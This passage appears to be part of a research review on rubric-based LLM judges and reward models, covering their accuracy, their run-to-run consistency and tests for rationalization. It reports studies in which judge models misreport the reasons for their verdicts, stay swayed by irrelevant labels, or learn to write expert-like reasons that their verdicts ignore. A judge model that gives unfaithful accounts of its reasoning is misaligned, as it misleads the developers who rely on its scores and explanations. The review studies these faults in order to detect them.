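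Eight answers form 28 pairs, so an average of about 2.4 pairs changed order. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet tell which rankings were more accurate. But the rubric can't have changed accuracy by more than 8.5 percentage points, because the rankings with and without it differ on only 8.5% of pairs.

A small effect is unsurprising here. The judges could ignore their rubric scores when ranking the answers, and a capable model would probably consider all five criteria anyway. Many pairs were also easy, since one model's answers came first in 69% of the rankings and two models' answers were usually near the bottom. The study therefore has little bearing on criteria written for a particular question.

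### Why the results differ

The way the pairs were selected explains much of the difference between the medical study and *RubricBench*. *RubricBench* favors pairs in which a longer or better-formatted answer fails an important requirement. Judges need a short list of requirements for such pairs, and two of them did worse than random guessing without one. On ordinary pairs, where the more polished answer is often better, human rubrics would probably add less than 27 points.

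The judge's size also matters, but it doesn't explain all the results. Small models often write poor rubrics and have trouble recognizing that they are poor, which fits the results for Tulu3-8B. But with self-written criteria, GPT-4o lost 12.7 points on JudgeBench, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 on RubricBench. The choice of test and how the judge applied the criteria seem to have mattered more than size here.

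The studies also chose their "good" criteria in different ways. GPT-5 selected them in *C2* after seeing both answers, while people wrote them from the request in RubricBench. The second method supports a stronger conclusion about what query-specific criteria can achieve, but it requires two annotators and a reviewer for every request. The small gains in RubricBench and the frequent losses elsewhere are the most relevant results for criteria that a model writes unaided.

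### Accuracy and fidelity

If the same judge agrees with human preferences more often on new pairs when it uses criteria written from the request alone, those criteria probably contain something that people care about. A single correct verdict is much weaker evidence, since an irrelevant criterion can also favor the right answer.

In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the criteria drift far from the request. A user wants a sales email for a website optimization service, "as short as possible" and focused on revenue. The first rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The refined rubric has thirty, including criteria that reward an analogy, industry case studies, an outline of the process and details of technologies such as caching. An email that met all thirty would be long and fairly technical. This is only one example, but it comes from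 the method with the highest accuracy in the study.

Accuracy depends on both the choice of criteria and the judge's skill in applying them, so wrong verdicts don't always mean that the criteria were bad. Even with human rubrics, the judges in RubricBench were wrong on at least 14% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one but still chose B for its better explanation. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests judges on one criterion at a time, found that GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled on hard cases.

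In *RubricBench*, five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. CheckEval recovered more human criteria than OpenRubric and wrote fewer unmatched ones, but it predicted preferences less accurately (53.8% versus 57.8%, with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge).

Kawabata and Sugawara read 80 rubrics that Qwen3-8B wrote before it was trained on verdicts and 80 that it wrote afterward, without knowing which were which. Training made the rubrics more faithful overall. The share with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%, and the share that were purely vague fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. But the share with requirements that went beyond the request rose from 12.5% to 18.8%, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed. The researchers think the model sometimes added requirements to sharpen the contrast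 between the answers.

Human criteria aren't a perfect standard either. The annotators thought an answer to the savings question should avoid any calculation based on a guessed interest rate, but some users would prefer a rough figure with the assumption clearly stated. A rubric that allowed this would look wrong against the annotators' list, even though it might describe what those users wanted.

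## Repeat measurements: whether the same answer gets the same score

Accuracy is an average over many verdicts, so it can stay the same while individual verdicts change from run to run. If letter A scores 8 on one run and 6 on the next, while letter B scores 7 both times, training favors a different letter each time. Researchers measure how much verdicts change by repeating a judgment and changing one thing, such as the order of the answers, the judge or the rubric.

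### One rubric for every comparison

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a consistency test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers twice, once in each order, making 30 judgments. The judge may call a tie.

SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the two answers changes the verdict. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

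Suppose a judge compares letters A and B in both orders and prefers whichever comes first. The pair is unstable, and changing one of the two judgments repairs it. Now suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to a third letter C, and C to A, in both orders. Each pair is stable, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Repairing this takes two changes, because the judgments in both orders have to change for one of the pairs.

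The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The hard set is closer to training, where one policy writes all the answers to a query.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
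| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The last row comes from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. It isn't directly comparable to the models' rows, which measure how often a judge disagrees with itself. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the last row measures how often people disagree with one another.

A pair is unstable when the judge gives different verdicts on the same two answers, and every unstable pair needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, 25% of the 15 pairs were unstable, which accounts for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. Unstable pairs were therefore the main problem, and circular preferences added little.

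Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write a rubric once for each question and reuse it for every pair of answers to that question. Instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge with 40% unstable pairs would still have about 34%. The effect is modest but larger than that of a three-judge panel, which improved on its best member by only 2–4% on the hard set.

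This is evidence for frozen criteria only. SAGE didn't test a judge that writes a new rubric for every comparison, so it can't show whether response-aware criteria are more or less consistent than no rubric. It also doesn't establish that shifting criteria caused the instability. Longer reasoning also made another judge, gpt-oss-120b, more consistent, so the rubric may have helped partly by making the judge think about the question first. The right control would be a judge that writes an equally long rubric before each comparison.

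### A new rubric for the same task

A model that writes frozen criteria would probably produce a different list if it ran again on the same query. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters for patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without seeing any of the patches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code as it stood before the fix and wrote about ten yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then marked each patch against the criteria, and the score was the weighted share that the patch met.

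The researchers treat a rubric as a sample of all the task's requirements, as an exam samples from a course. Item-sampling error occurs when the rubric leaves out a real requirement or includes something the task doesn't require. Rating error occurs when the judge marks a criterion wrongly. For the deposit letter, it would be an item-sampling error if the rubric didn't ask for a deadline, and a rating error if the judge overlooked a deadline that the letter clearly states.

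To see how much each kind of error varies, they generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks and judged four patches per task five times under each rubric.

| Measure | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement between rankings (1 = identical) | 0.960 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Tasks with exactly the same order of patches | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

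Changing the rubric moved scores about four times as much as repeating the judgment did. In a larger set of 1,451 patches, each scored once under each rubric, a patch's scores differed by about 0.11 on average between two rubrics. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote independently for the same task also led to mixed verdicts in 27 of 45 test environments.

We can estimate how much of the variation comes from the rubric because the variances of independent errors add. The judging variance is 0.020², or 0.0004. The variance between rubrics is 0.0814², or about 0.0066. That second figure is based on scores that each average five judgments, so it includes about 0.0001 of judging noise. Subtracting this leaves 0.0065 for the rubric. A single judgment under a new rubric therefore has a variance of about 0.0069, and the rubric accounts for 94% of it. This estimate is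 approximate because the published standard deviations are averages over tasks.

The same arithmetic shows what averaging can achieve.

| Rubrics | Judgments under each rubric | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.042 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.021 |

Judging a patch four times under one rubric hardly helps, because the rubric's peculiarities affect all four judgments. Averaging over four rubrics halves the spread in scores. DeepSeek's voting over many sets of principles works the same way.

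Four rubrics also cost four times as much as one. Gerek and colleagues paid about 25 cents per rubric and half a cent per judgment, so four would cost about a dollar per task plus two cents per patch. Rubrics for a deposit letter would cost less because the criteria writer has no code to explore.

### What a change of rubric does to training

Part of this variation may not affect training. If developers train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization, only differences from the average score for a query matter, so a rubric that lowers every score by 0.08 has no effect. But in the coding study, a new rubric often changed the ranking of the patches too.

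The problem would be worse if each answer had its own rubric, as in the set-up that Hu and colleagues criticized. Suppose one patch would score 0.10 higher than another when averaged over many rubrics. If we scored each patch once, under its own rubric, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the worse patch would score higher about 20% of the time. This would almost never happen if both patches shared a rubric that raised or lowered their scores equally. Real shared rubrics fall between these cases because they can favor one patch over the other.

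More reassuringly, separating good patches from bad ones in the coding study depended much less on the particular rubric. For 77 of the tasks, some patches passed the project's tests and others failed. The researchers calculated how often a rubric scored a passing patch higher than a failing one, counting ties as half. The average over these tasks was 0.842 for both the first and second sets of rubrics and 0.818 for the third.

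One reason is that good and bad patches were usually far apart. Across all of the roughly 7,300 patches, those that passed averaged 0.84 and those that failed averaged 0.51, a gap four times the spread between rubrics. Averaging over tasks also hides changes within them. When rubrics were regenerated, the new set often did less well on tasks where the earlier set had done well, and correlations between sets were only 0.58 to 0.74. SAGE has a similar pattern. The overall instability of a small Qwen judge had a standard deviation of about 0.0015 over ten complete runs, although swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 39% of the hard pairs.

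How reassuring this is depends on how the scores are used. Someone comparing two coding systems over hundreds of tasks can rely on the average. But in training, each score immediately affects the policy, and the answers to a query may be close in quality. Random errors partly cancel out over a long run, but they still make learning slower and noisier.

Repeated judgments differ little on average, but the judge occasionally makes large errors. One task was to set a new default for file permissions. Four systems made the same effective change and nothing else, but under the same rubric, three of their patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Raising the judge's reasoning setting to medium increased the spread between repeated scores from 0.020 to 0.030 and shifted the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. In SAGE, by contrast, more reasoning improved consistency,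 so developers probably need to test their own judge.

### How similar the criteria are

A change in score doesn't show how much the list of criteria changed. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, compared the lists directly. Their reward model judges pairs of AI-made images and writes response-aware criteria, usually three to five, with weights that add up to 1. For each instruction and pair of images, they had the model write five rubrics, matched the criteria by meaning, and measured their similarity, with a maximum of 1. They also compared rubrics for different instructions.

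| Rubrics compared | Image generation | Image editing |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different instruction of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Instruction of a different type | 0.563 | 0.612 |

Kan and colleagues conclude that repeated rubrics are largely consistent. The figures in the first row look less impressive next to the third, where even rubrics for different types of instruction score around 0.6. The weights of matched criteria differed by 0.10 to 0.11 on average. The researchers call this difference small, but it's roughly a third of a typical weight, which is about 0.3 in a rubric with three or four criteria. A shift that large can decide a close comparison. They didn't report how often a new rubric changed the verdict.

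Different models agree less on what to look for. Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each write criteria for 400 image comparisons. Two models shared at least one criterion in 91.5% of cases, but the average overlap was 53%. All three models were told which image people had preferred, which may have steered them toward the same criteria and so raised the overlap.

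Giving every judge the same list of criteria removes this source of disagreement, but judges can still disagree over what the criteria mean. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models write criteria for a whole dataset and then had other models apply them. Because the criteria were fixed, any difference in scores comes from the judges. The researchers measured agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated.

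On conversations, judges who applied criteria written by Llama-3.3-70B reached correlations of 0.73 to 0.81. Criteria written by GPT-4o did less well, with 0.78 for depth but only 0.40 for creativity. On summaries of biomedical papers, no criterion from either model exceeded 0.20, and GPT-4o's criterion about correct terminology scored 0.00. Judges can recognize a coherent conversation without special knowledge, but they need to understand the biology to tell whether a summary is accurate. The summaries may also have differed little in quality, which would lower the correlation.

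Some judges also applied their own criteria inconsistently. Siro and colleagues had each model score the biomedical summaries twice, once with sample scores in its instructions and once without. GPT-4o's two sets of scores agreed 92% of the time, compared with 41% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better on biomedical text.

### Two tenants with the same problem

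So far, each test has repeated a judgment on the same query. Treating similar queries alike may be harder, because a reward model usually judges one query at a time.

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argue that decisions that look sensible one by one can form a pattern that the people who made them would reject. They support this with an experiment on punitive damages and on how people value public goods. One cause is that people compare a case mainly with others in its category. A juror who hears only about a large fraud may compare it with other frauds, find it outrageous and award a large sum, while one who hears only about a moderate injury may compare it with worse injuries and award less. Someone who saw both cases together might decide that the injury deserved more.

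A second cause is what Sunstein and colleagues call the translation problem. People have no principled way to turn moral disapproval into dollars or years in prison, so their figures differ widely.

Reward models may have both problems. An 8 for a deposit letter and an 8 for a eulogy may not mean the same thing, because the judge has no common scale for them. This matters less when training only compares answers to the same query, but similar queries can still get different criteria. Written criteria can ease the translation problem, since a judge that counts how many of four requirements a letter meets has less freedom than one that picks a number from 1 to 10.

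None of these studies gave a reward model pairs of near-identical queries to see whether it treated them alike. Kan and colleagues came closest, finding that rubrics for instructions of the same type were only 0.03 to 0.04 more similar than rubrics for instructions of different types. But two instructions of the same type can call for quite different images, so dissimilar criteria may be appropriate.

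The coding study gives a rough idea of how large the inconsistency could be, because generating a second rubric for the same task is like receiving the same query twice. Scores for identical coding tasks had a standard deviation of 0.08, and scores for slightly different tasks are unlikely to vary less if the model writes each rubric independently. A single fixed list would remove this variation, but it might increase rating error. The 0.020 for repeated judgments comes from specific criteria about code, and judges may apply a criterion like "be helpful" less consistently.

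Researchers could test this directly by rewording the tenant's request, changing her name and the sum, and having the model write new criteria for each version. They could then score the same letter under each set of criteria, changing only the name and sum to match. If the scores varied no more than they do when the model repeatedly writes criteria for the original request, the cause would be ordinary sampling variation, which averaging reduces. If they varied more, the model would be reacting to details that shouldn't matter.

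Showing the criteria writer earlier rubrics might also help. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a system that finds rubrics for similar queries and gives them to the model as examples. This brought the model's rubrics closer to those written by people and helped judges prefer good answers. Two tenants whose requests led the system to the same examples would probably get more similar criteria, but this is a guess, because the study's main comparisons were with human rubrics.

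### When judges agree but are wrong

A judge that gives opposite verdicts on the same two answers must be wrong at least once. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate, but in SAGE the less consistent judges tended to be less accurate. Across thirteen models, the correlation between rank on instability and rank on errors for questions with known answers was 0.89.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found two small judges whose scores were consistent but correlated weakly with human ratings. Each judge scored 300 answers three times under one fixed rubric. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. The raters agreed closely with one another, so noisy human scores don't explain the low correlations. Llama-3-8B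 overrated the answers by an average of 23 points out of 100.

Averaging over rubrics, like DeepSeek's voting, can't remove errors that all the rubrics share. Gerek and colleagues also scored the patches the projects' own developers had accepted, which presumably solve the problem. These averaged 0.81, and 9.4% scored below 0.5. Some patches may have had real shortcomings, and the judge may have made mistakes, but some criteria probably demanded things the task didn't require.

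Making criteria clearer can also make judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested a way to repair rubrics without human labels. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and had five judges from three companies apply them. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria the judges disagreed on most and, for comparison, an equal number of the other criteria.

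On news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 from a baseline of 0.577, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with human experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. On medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers set in advance.

On the summaries, rewriting the other criteria barely raised agreement between the judges, but it brought them slightly closer to the experts than rewriting the disputed criteria did, with rank correlations of 0.516 and 0.494. That difference may be due to chance, but it may also arise because a rewrite can settle on the wrong meaning. Judges often disagree about a criterion because it has more than one reasonable meaning, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the rewrite picks the one people had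 in mind. If "makes a clear demand" became "states the sum in the first sentence", judges would agree almost perfectly about which deposit letters passed, but they would always fail a good letter that opened with the tenant's address and move-out date.

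## Tests for rationalization in people and in models

A judge can give letter A the same score on every run and still misreport the reasons for it. Repeating the judgment won't reveal this, because the stated reasons may be just as stable as the score. Researchers instead change one thing that should matter, or one that shouldn't, and see whether the verdict and the stated reasons change too. They used this method on people long before reward models.

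### Choosing a police chief

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess applicants for jobs stereotypically associated with one sex, such as police chief. Some participants read about a streetwise applicant with little formal education, and others about an educated applicant with less street experience. The researchers varied the applicant's sex independently of these credentials. Participants then rated the applicant's strengths and how much each credential mattered for the job.

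Participants saw the same strengths in men and women with the same record, but they changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to whatever credentials the man had. For a job as a professor of women's studies, they gave more weight to the woman's credentials. No single rating looks biased, since a police chief can obviously use an education. The bias appears only when one compares groups that read about different applicants.

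In a further experiment, some participants committed to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped cause the discrimination. If participants had chosen the man on other grounds and cited the criteria only to justify that choice, committing to the criteria early should have made little difference.

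These experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) describes a preregistered replication, conducted with a member of the original team, of work on how people rationalize gender discrimination in hiring. The researchers tested the original explanation against three others, including that liberal views drive people's choices and that participants guess the study's purpose. Both are serious concerns, because someone who guesses that an experiment is about sexism may choose differently from someone making a real hire.

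The design carries over well to reward models. Suppose we suspect that a model prefers long letters. We could write one pair in which the long letter cites the deposit statute and the short one sets a deadline, and a second pair that swaps these features. If the model's main criterion is citations for the first pair and deadlines for the second, it is choosing criteria that favor the long letter. We could then have it write criteria from the tenant's request alone. If its preference for long letters disappears, tailoring the criteria to the letters was probably part of the cause.

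### Judges and their written reasons

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the briefs portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The portrayal had no legal relevance, and law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

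The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The rule from the 1943 *Chenery* decision wouldn't have caught this, because the judges gave their reasons when they decided.

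Each judge saw only one version of the case, so the experiment can't show which judges were influenced by the defendant's character. There were about 16 judges per defendant, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 45 percent, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

In a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied the law, its form (rule or standard), and which party deserved sympathy. This time sympathy had no detectable effect. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. This is a problem for Scalia's argument that general rules restrain the judge, although the experiment tested only one case.

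*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the war crimes experiment with GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. GPT-4o behaved more like law students than like judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students at elite law schools and found that the judges decided according to sympathy, while the students followed the law.

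Models may still rationalize. Sympathy for a defendant is a human weakness, and a fair test of a model would vary things known to sway models, such as the length or order of the answers. It's also not always clear which departures from the law are mistakes. When Posner and Saran later gave the accident case to newer models, they counted every departure as an error, but acknowledged that a judge applying a standard may have discretion to depart from the obvious reading.

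### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

The judges' experiment compared groups that read different briefs. A cheaper approach is to compare a model's reasons with reasons that people gave for the same preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call the overlap rationale consistency and measure it in four steps:

- GPT-5 splits an expert's written explanation into separate, concrete points and drops the vague ones. The researchers keep cases with three to seven points.
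- The model under test lists its five most important reasons and then picks the better answer.
- Another model matches these reasons to the expert's points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad reason such as "follows the instructions better" can't count several times.
- The match scores are added up, divided by the number of expert points, and averaged over all cases.

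In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Of two sets, the experts preferred the second because the first exceeded the limit, left out the product's name and used hashtags. They also noted that the second set omitted a phrase the user had asked for. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, picked the second set. o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini matched none. It praised the emojis and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the ads' length.

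The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. Part of the gap comes from the method, since a model that lists five reasons can't match more than five of seven points, or 71%. A model may also notice real merits that the expert didn't mention. And the experts' written explanations may leave out what influenced their judgments, just as the federal judges' reasons did.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models in two ways. They rewarded one version only for the right verdict. For the other, they multiplied the verdict reward (1 or 0) by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict scored zero and a right verdict with poor reasons scored low. The score for reasons depends on their order. Suppose an expert made three points about the landlord letters and the model matches two of them. If the matches are the model's first and second reasons, the score is (1/1 + 2/2)/3,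 or 0.67. If they are its second and fourth reasons, it is (1/2 + 2/4)/3, or 0.33.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons less like the experts', which agrees with the decline that Chen, Zhao and colleagues found in accuracy on individual criteria. Rewarding reasons reversed the decline on general tasks, where the training data came from, and mostly prevented a loss on creative writing. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it also raised the accuracy of the larger of two models from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench.

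The jump in one-sided praise is the most suggestive result. Wang and colleagues think the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. That may be right, but the reward could also explain the praise. If "B is more detailed" earns the same reward as a careful comparison, training gives the model no incentive to write the comparison, however it reached its verdict. Wang and colleagues also call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, and these results don't require any intention to deceive.

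In another experiment, rewarding only the reasons led the model to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. So a model can learn to write the reasons an expert would give without using them to decide. Rewarding verdicts and reasons together improves both, but it doesn't test whether the verdicts depend on the reasons.

Human explanations are expensive, which limits this kind of training. *EnGRICH* uses 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to train a separate model that lists the points a sound critique should cover. It then applies that model to another 48,000 comparisons that have only a preferred answer. This led to higher accuracy than rewarding rationale consistency, although the rationale-consistency version could train only on the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. Here too, the reward depends on whether the critique covers the right points, and a critique could cover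 them even if it didn't determine the verdict.

### Changing the label and keeping the text

Adding an irrelevant label is a more direct test. If a judge changes its verdict because of the label but attributes the new verdict to the quality of the writing, its explanation is at least incomplete.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model summarize the same document twice, with the same content in different words. Two people each checked 100 pairs of summaries, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Five small judge models then compared 1,000 pairs, first without labels and then with one summary labeled as written by a language model and the other by an older technique.

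The judges used three methods. In the first, they gave only a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, they assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, they used the same four criteria but first wrote notes that quoted the texts. They couldn't change these notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them alone.

The table shows how often in 1,000 comparisons the judges chose the summary that was labeled "language model" in the labeled condition. The ranges cover the five judges.

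| Method | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 460–550 | 750–1,000 |
| Four fixed criteria | 97–206 | 660–920 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34–93 | 39–90 |

Fixed criteria did little to protect judges from the label's influence. Judges given these criteria called most pairs ties when there were no labels, which was correct, but adding the label turned most of those ties into wins. "Fluency" and "completeness" are loose enough that a judge can use them to favor either of two similar summaries. Although the criteria were set before the judge saw the summaries, the judge decided how well each summary met them after seeing the label.

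Proof-Before-Preference almost eliminated the effect. Its judges still called 82–93% of pairs ties, which is the right answer for nearly equal summaries. But a judge that calls almost everything a tie is also hard to sway, and a reward model has to detect small differences between answers. These nearly equal pairs can't show whether the method preserves that ability.

The evidence about the explanations is weaker. For cases where misleading labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues used software to check whether the explanation's wording was closer to a description of the side the label favored or to a description of the other side. It was closer to the description of the favored side in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B, 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0–10% for the other three judges. An explanation that ignored the label would still be closer to one of the two descriptions,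 so 43% doesn't show that the label had any influence. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about which summary the misleading labels favored.

Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries, reported no confidence intervals, did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, and used explanation scores that may depend on the software. They also consider stability under changed labels necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy explanations. For example, a judge could ignore every label, prefer the longer summary each time and explain its choice by "completeness".

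To test for this, they padded one summary with redundant text. By their measure, 30–55% of explanations echoed the padding when judges gave a direct verdict, 48–70% when judges used the four fixed criteria, and 15–26% with Proof-Before-Preference.

### Reversing the meaning of a criterion

Another test keeps the answer and changes the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) used medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether an answer met one of these criteria. A second model then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge decided again. A judge that follows the criterion should usually change its verdict.

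| Judge's two verdicts | Answers by Gemma | Answers by LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

The two columns are easy to mistake for two judges. Gemma and LLaMA wrote the answers, and the same judge assessed both sets.

When the verdict stayed the same, it was nearly always "not met". The judge may have a habit of saying no, but both verdicts may also have been right. For example, Letter B has no deadline, so it would fail both "sets a reasonable deadline" and the reversed version, "sets an unreasonable deadline". Only an exact negation, such as "does not set a reasonable deadline", guarantees that one version is true. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand whether the reversed criteria reversed the intended meaning, but "unreasonable deadline" would arguably pass that check. The answers also came from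 fairly weak models, which probably failed many criteria in any form. The figures of 16.8% and 32.2% therefore likely exaggerate how often the judge ignored the criterion.

A companion test avoids part of this problem. The researchers kept the criterion and had a model write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge got both right 37.7% of the time, got both wrong 17.8% of the time, and gave both answers the same verdict 44.4% of the time. Coin flips would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge did a little better than chance. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

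Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small program to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion's wording, without access to the conversation or the answer. On the medical data, it was right about 80–88% of the time, with "met" and "not met" weighted equally. This is a warning to developers that a verdict can be largely predictable before the policy has written anything. It doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

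If a judge doesn't respond to what a criterion means, it hardly matters who wrote the criterion or when. A developer could publish a fixed list that everyone understands while the scores depend on something else. The same would be true of criteria written for one query, as the clinicians' were. However, Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and some judges, such as Kawabata and Sugawara's, clearly used their rubrics, so developers have to test the judge they plan to use.

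### Three faults that look alike

Suppose a reward model prefers letter B, the longer of two letters, and gives "cites the statute" as its main criterion. The model may have chosen this criterion to justify a preference for the longer letter. It may have decided by length and ignored the criterion. Or it may have based its verdict on the criterion, which is a poor one because tenants don't need citations. All three produce the same text, but they call for different tests.

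| Fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose the criteria to fit a verdict | Swap merits between the letters, or compare with criteria written from the request alone | The criteria follow the favored letter |
| The judge ignored the criteria | Negate or remove a criterion and keep the letters the same | The verdict stays the same when it should change |
| The criteria decided the verdict but were bad | Compare with criteria that people wrote from the request | The list omits real requirements or adds false ones |

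No one test can replace the others. If we tell a new judge to "prefer letters without legal citations", it may well switch to letter A. That would show that the judge follows criteria, but the original model could still have picked "cites the statute" to suit letter B. *RubricBench* can identify bad criteria, but a judge whose criteria match its human-written lists may not have used those criteria. Low rationale consistency suggests a fault but doesn't identify which of the three caused it.

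Removing a criterion may leave the verdict unchanged even if the judge relied on it, because an overlapping criterion can still support the verdict. If the list contains both "cites the statute" and "shows legal knowledge", a tester would have to remove both before concluding that the judge ignored them.

DeepSeek's hinted sampling could help check these tests, because the prompt gives the model the verdict in advance. If a test for tailored criteria doesn't distinguish these judgments from ordinary ones, it is probably not sensitive enough to rely on.

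The remedies differ as well. Writing the criteria earlier can prevent tailoring, but it won't correct a judge that ignores them. A better judge will apply bad criteria more faithfully, which could make the verdicts worse.

### Is it enough to commit first?

Writing criteria before seeing the answers prevents the tailoring that Uhlmann and Cohen found, and it takes little effort with a language model. In SAGE, reusing one rubric per question also made verdicts more consistent.

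But early commitment protects only the choice of criteria. In Tapwal and colleagues' experiment, the judges with four criteria fixed in advance still followed the labels. To prevent this, the judge also has to commit to its findings. For example, before comparing the letters, it could quote the sentence that sets a deadline. This works best for narrow criteria.

Hiding the answers also doesn't remove a bias that the criteria writer learned from its training examples, such as a tendency to list "thorough legal background" as a criterion. Researchers can detect such a bias by comparing the writer's criteria with human-written ones over many queries.

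Committing to criteria before seeing any outputs also has a drawback, because people often learn what they want by looking at examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the specific outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

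In the landlord example, a criteria writer may not think to require the tenant's forwarding address. If one letter includes it, the omission in the other becomes obvious, since the landlord needs to know where to send the check. It would be odd to ignore the omission just because the list was already final.

However, criteria drift is not always learning. Shankar and colleagues saw people add criteria when they noticed new kinds of errors, but also reinterpret existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. The second change resembles Uhlmann and Cohen's finding that people adjusted the standard to fit the candidate. People may say they now understand the task better whether they have discovered a requirement or lowered their standard, so their explanation alone may not show which happened.

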